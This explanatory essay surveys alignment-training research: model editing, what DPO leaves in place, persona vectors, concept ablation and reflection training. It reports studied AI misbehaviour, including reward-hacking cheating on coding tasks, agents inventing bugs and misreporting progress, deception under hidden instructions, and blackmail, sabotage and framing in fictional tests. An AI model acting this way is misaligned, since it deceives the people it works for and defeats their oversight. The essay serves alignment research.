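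Even the first kind looks weaker in realistic use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edited models on ordinary question answering and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier work. The main cause of the gap was that the earlier tests supplied the correct preceding tokens as the model answered, so a model that would have gone wrong at the first word still got credit for the rest. Making many edits in a row caused further damage, and current methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits.

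### What preference training leaves in place

Developers usually install a constraint by training the model on examples of better and worse answers, and rarely by editing one matrix. This training, too, can suppress the original behaviour without removing it.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They found vectors in the MLP layers of GPT-2 medium that promote toxic language. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the non-toxic continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. The model became much less toxic, but the toxic vectors had hardly changed. Small changes across many layers had moved the residual stream away from the region that activates them. When the researchers made a few of these vectors easier to activate, toxicity returned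 to about its original level.

Later work supports the finding that the toxic components survive, but not the idea that avoiding them explains most of the improvement. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) examined four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.1 8B. Reduced activity in the toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in many other neurons, some of which push the output away from toxicity. A developer therefore cannot judge such training by checking a few known components.

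*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related case of more serious behaviour. The researchers examined a model that had read fictional documents about cheating on programming tasks, then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Further safety training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

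They used the Jacobian lens to count words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the reply to 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function that checks credit card numbers. A comparison model without the documents or the reinforcement learning showed almost none. The words were already common after the documents alone, became more common after the reinforcement learning, and declined only partly after the safety training. Their persistence is consistent with the misbehaviour that also remained, so it does not show that a model that had stopped cheating altogether would still show them.

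### Keeping an unwanted trait out during training

If an unwanted trait is hard to remove afterwards, developers can try to stop the model from learning it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *Persona Vectors*. They start with a description of a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. A language model writes one set of instructions that encourage the trait and another that discourage it, and the researchers compute a difference-in-means vector from the activations under the two sets.

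The resulting vector can warn developers about a dataset before they train on it. For each prompt, they compare the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would give anyway:

expected shift = average of (activation for dataset answer − activation for model's own answer) · v

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length one. A large positive value suggests that the data will strengthen the trait. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the further fine-tuning moved the activations along a persona vector, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait afterward, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

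Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors during training. To stop a model from learning to flatter, they added the flattery vector to its activations while it trained on flattering answers. Because the vector already supplied the flattery, training put less pressure on the weights to change. After training they removed the vector, and the model flattered less than it would have with ordinary training. This method damaged general ability less than steering against the trait afterwards.

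Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction during training instead of adding it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) described it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. In one test, they trained a model on insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They identified directions associated with the unwanted concepts and ablated them throughout training, so that the model had to learn the task without them. They then ran the trained model without the ablation. Malicious answers fell about tenfold, and the model still learned the coding task.

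Both methods have a lasting effect on the weights, but someone has to identify the trait first. Both were designed to stop training from adding a trait, so they help much less with a constraint or false belief the model already has.

### Training a reflection that nobody asks for

Counterfactual reflection training, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is meant to change how an existing model behaves. It grew out of the Jacobian lens work. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different when asked to reflect might also change how it behaves when it isn't asked to.

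The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

- They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, had the model begin each one, and cut it off at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as disabling part of a program to silence a failing test.
- They added a question, for example whether there were principles it should be thinking about.
- They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
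- They removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the reflection. No other part of the text counted towards the training.

The model never practised the right action. The researchers then tested it without asking for reflection. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one by editing the code. The model had to write a progress summary. In 100 short scenarios, the model played a professional with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients pay more. A grader scored each answer from 0 (open admission or disclosure) to 1 (full deception).

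| | Invented bugs: before training | Invented bugs: after | Hidden instructions: before training | Hidden instructions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered activations | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Ethics-related directions ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" were more prominent in the lens readout before the model wrote anything. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for such words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second, and the second row of the table shows the results.

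In the first test, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged, which is strong evidence that the training worked largely through those concepts. In the second test, the ablation raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but this rise overstates the concepts' role because the ablation also made the untrained model more deceptive. With the directions ablated in both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 lower before the ablation. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest either concepts missing from their word list or changes that the lens cannot detect.

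An informal experiment with Qwen3 8B suggests that the method can also overcorrect. The experimenters first trained the model to praise users' answers to simple arithmetic problems, after which it agreed with 52% of wrong answers. Reflection training cut this to 2%, but the model then disputed 54% of correct answers, compared with 13% for the original Qwen. This was one small model, one training run and one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about Claude, but it shows why a low score on the target behaviour is not enough to judge the method.

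### Which lessons carry over

Counterfactual reflection training depends on what a model learns from one kind of text carrying over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens in Anthropic's alignment training more generally. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests where doing so would serve its goal. The table gives average rates of misbehaviour on the three tests for Claude Sonnet 4.

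| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More scenarios of this kind | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

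In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. Training on this data still did as well on the tests as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled them, and it produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios improved the test results without a matching improvement in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A model trained on thousands of invented traps may also get better at recognising traps.

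The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no additional training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This material wasn't about blackmail, but training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning learned different values because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

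Automated systems can now find such training fixes too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design training for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks already measure these problems, which makes them easier targets than concealed behaviour.

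In December 2026, Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report a clear example of narrow learning in *Teaching Claude Why*, along with ways to avoid it. But Anthropic had applied the better techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's statement suggests that they reduce the problem without solving it. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, which makes it hard to predict where the methods will fail.

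### Testing whether a change will last

An edit should survive a change of wording. Hase and colleagues therefore also scored edits on paraphrases, which they placed after some unrelated text. They paired this with a test for spillover, which uses a similar subject that the edit should leave alone. If the edit moves Paris to Italy, for example, the test asks about Marseille:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p after − p before| ÷ (0.5 + |p before − 0.5|)

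Here p is the probability that the model places Marseille in Italy. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.55, the score is 1 − 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. An edit needs high scores on both tests, because a model that answers "Italy" to everything would get a perfect score on paraphrases.

New contexts are a harder test, and they should differ from the training data in more than wording. If a model behaves well in chats, the developer should also test it as an agent with tools and question it about the change in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. The difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

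Tests of unrelated abilities usually cover subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They should also include cases that look like the target but call for the opposite response. The Qwen model had learned to be contrary, which showed up only in a test where the user's answers were correct. For a model trained to refuse less, such cases would be requests it should still refuse.

Finally, the change should survive further training, because developers keep training their models and other people fine-tune open ones. The evidence is mixed. When Kutasov and colleagues put models through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted, but that training pushed in the same direction as the documents, so it was a fairly gentle test. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that factual edits in five models weakened after fine-tuning, by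 amounts that depended on the editing method and the model. A developer who needs an edit to last would have to test it again after every later round of training.
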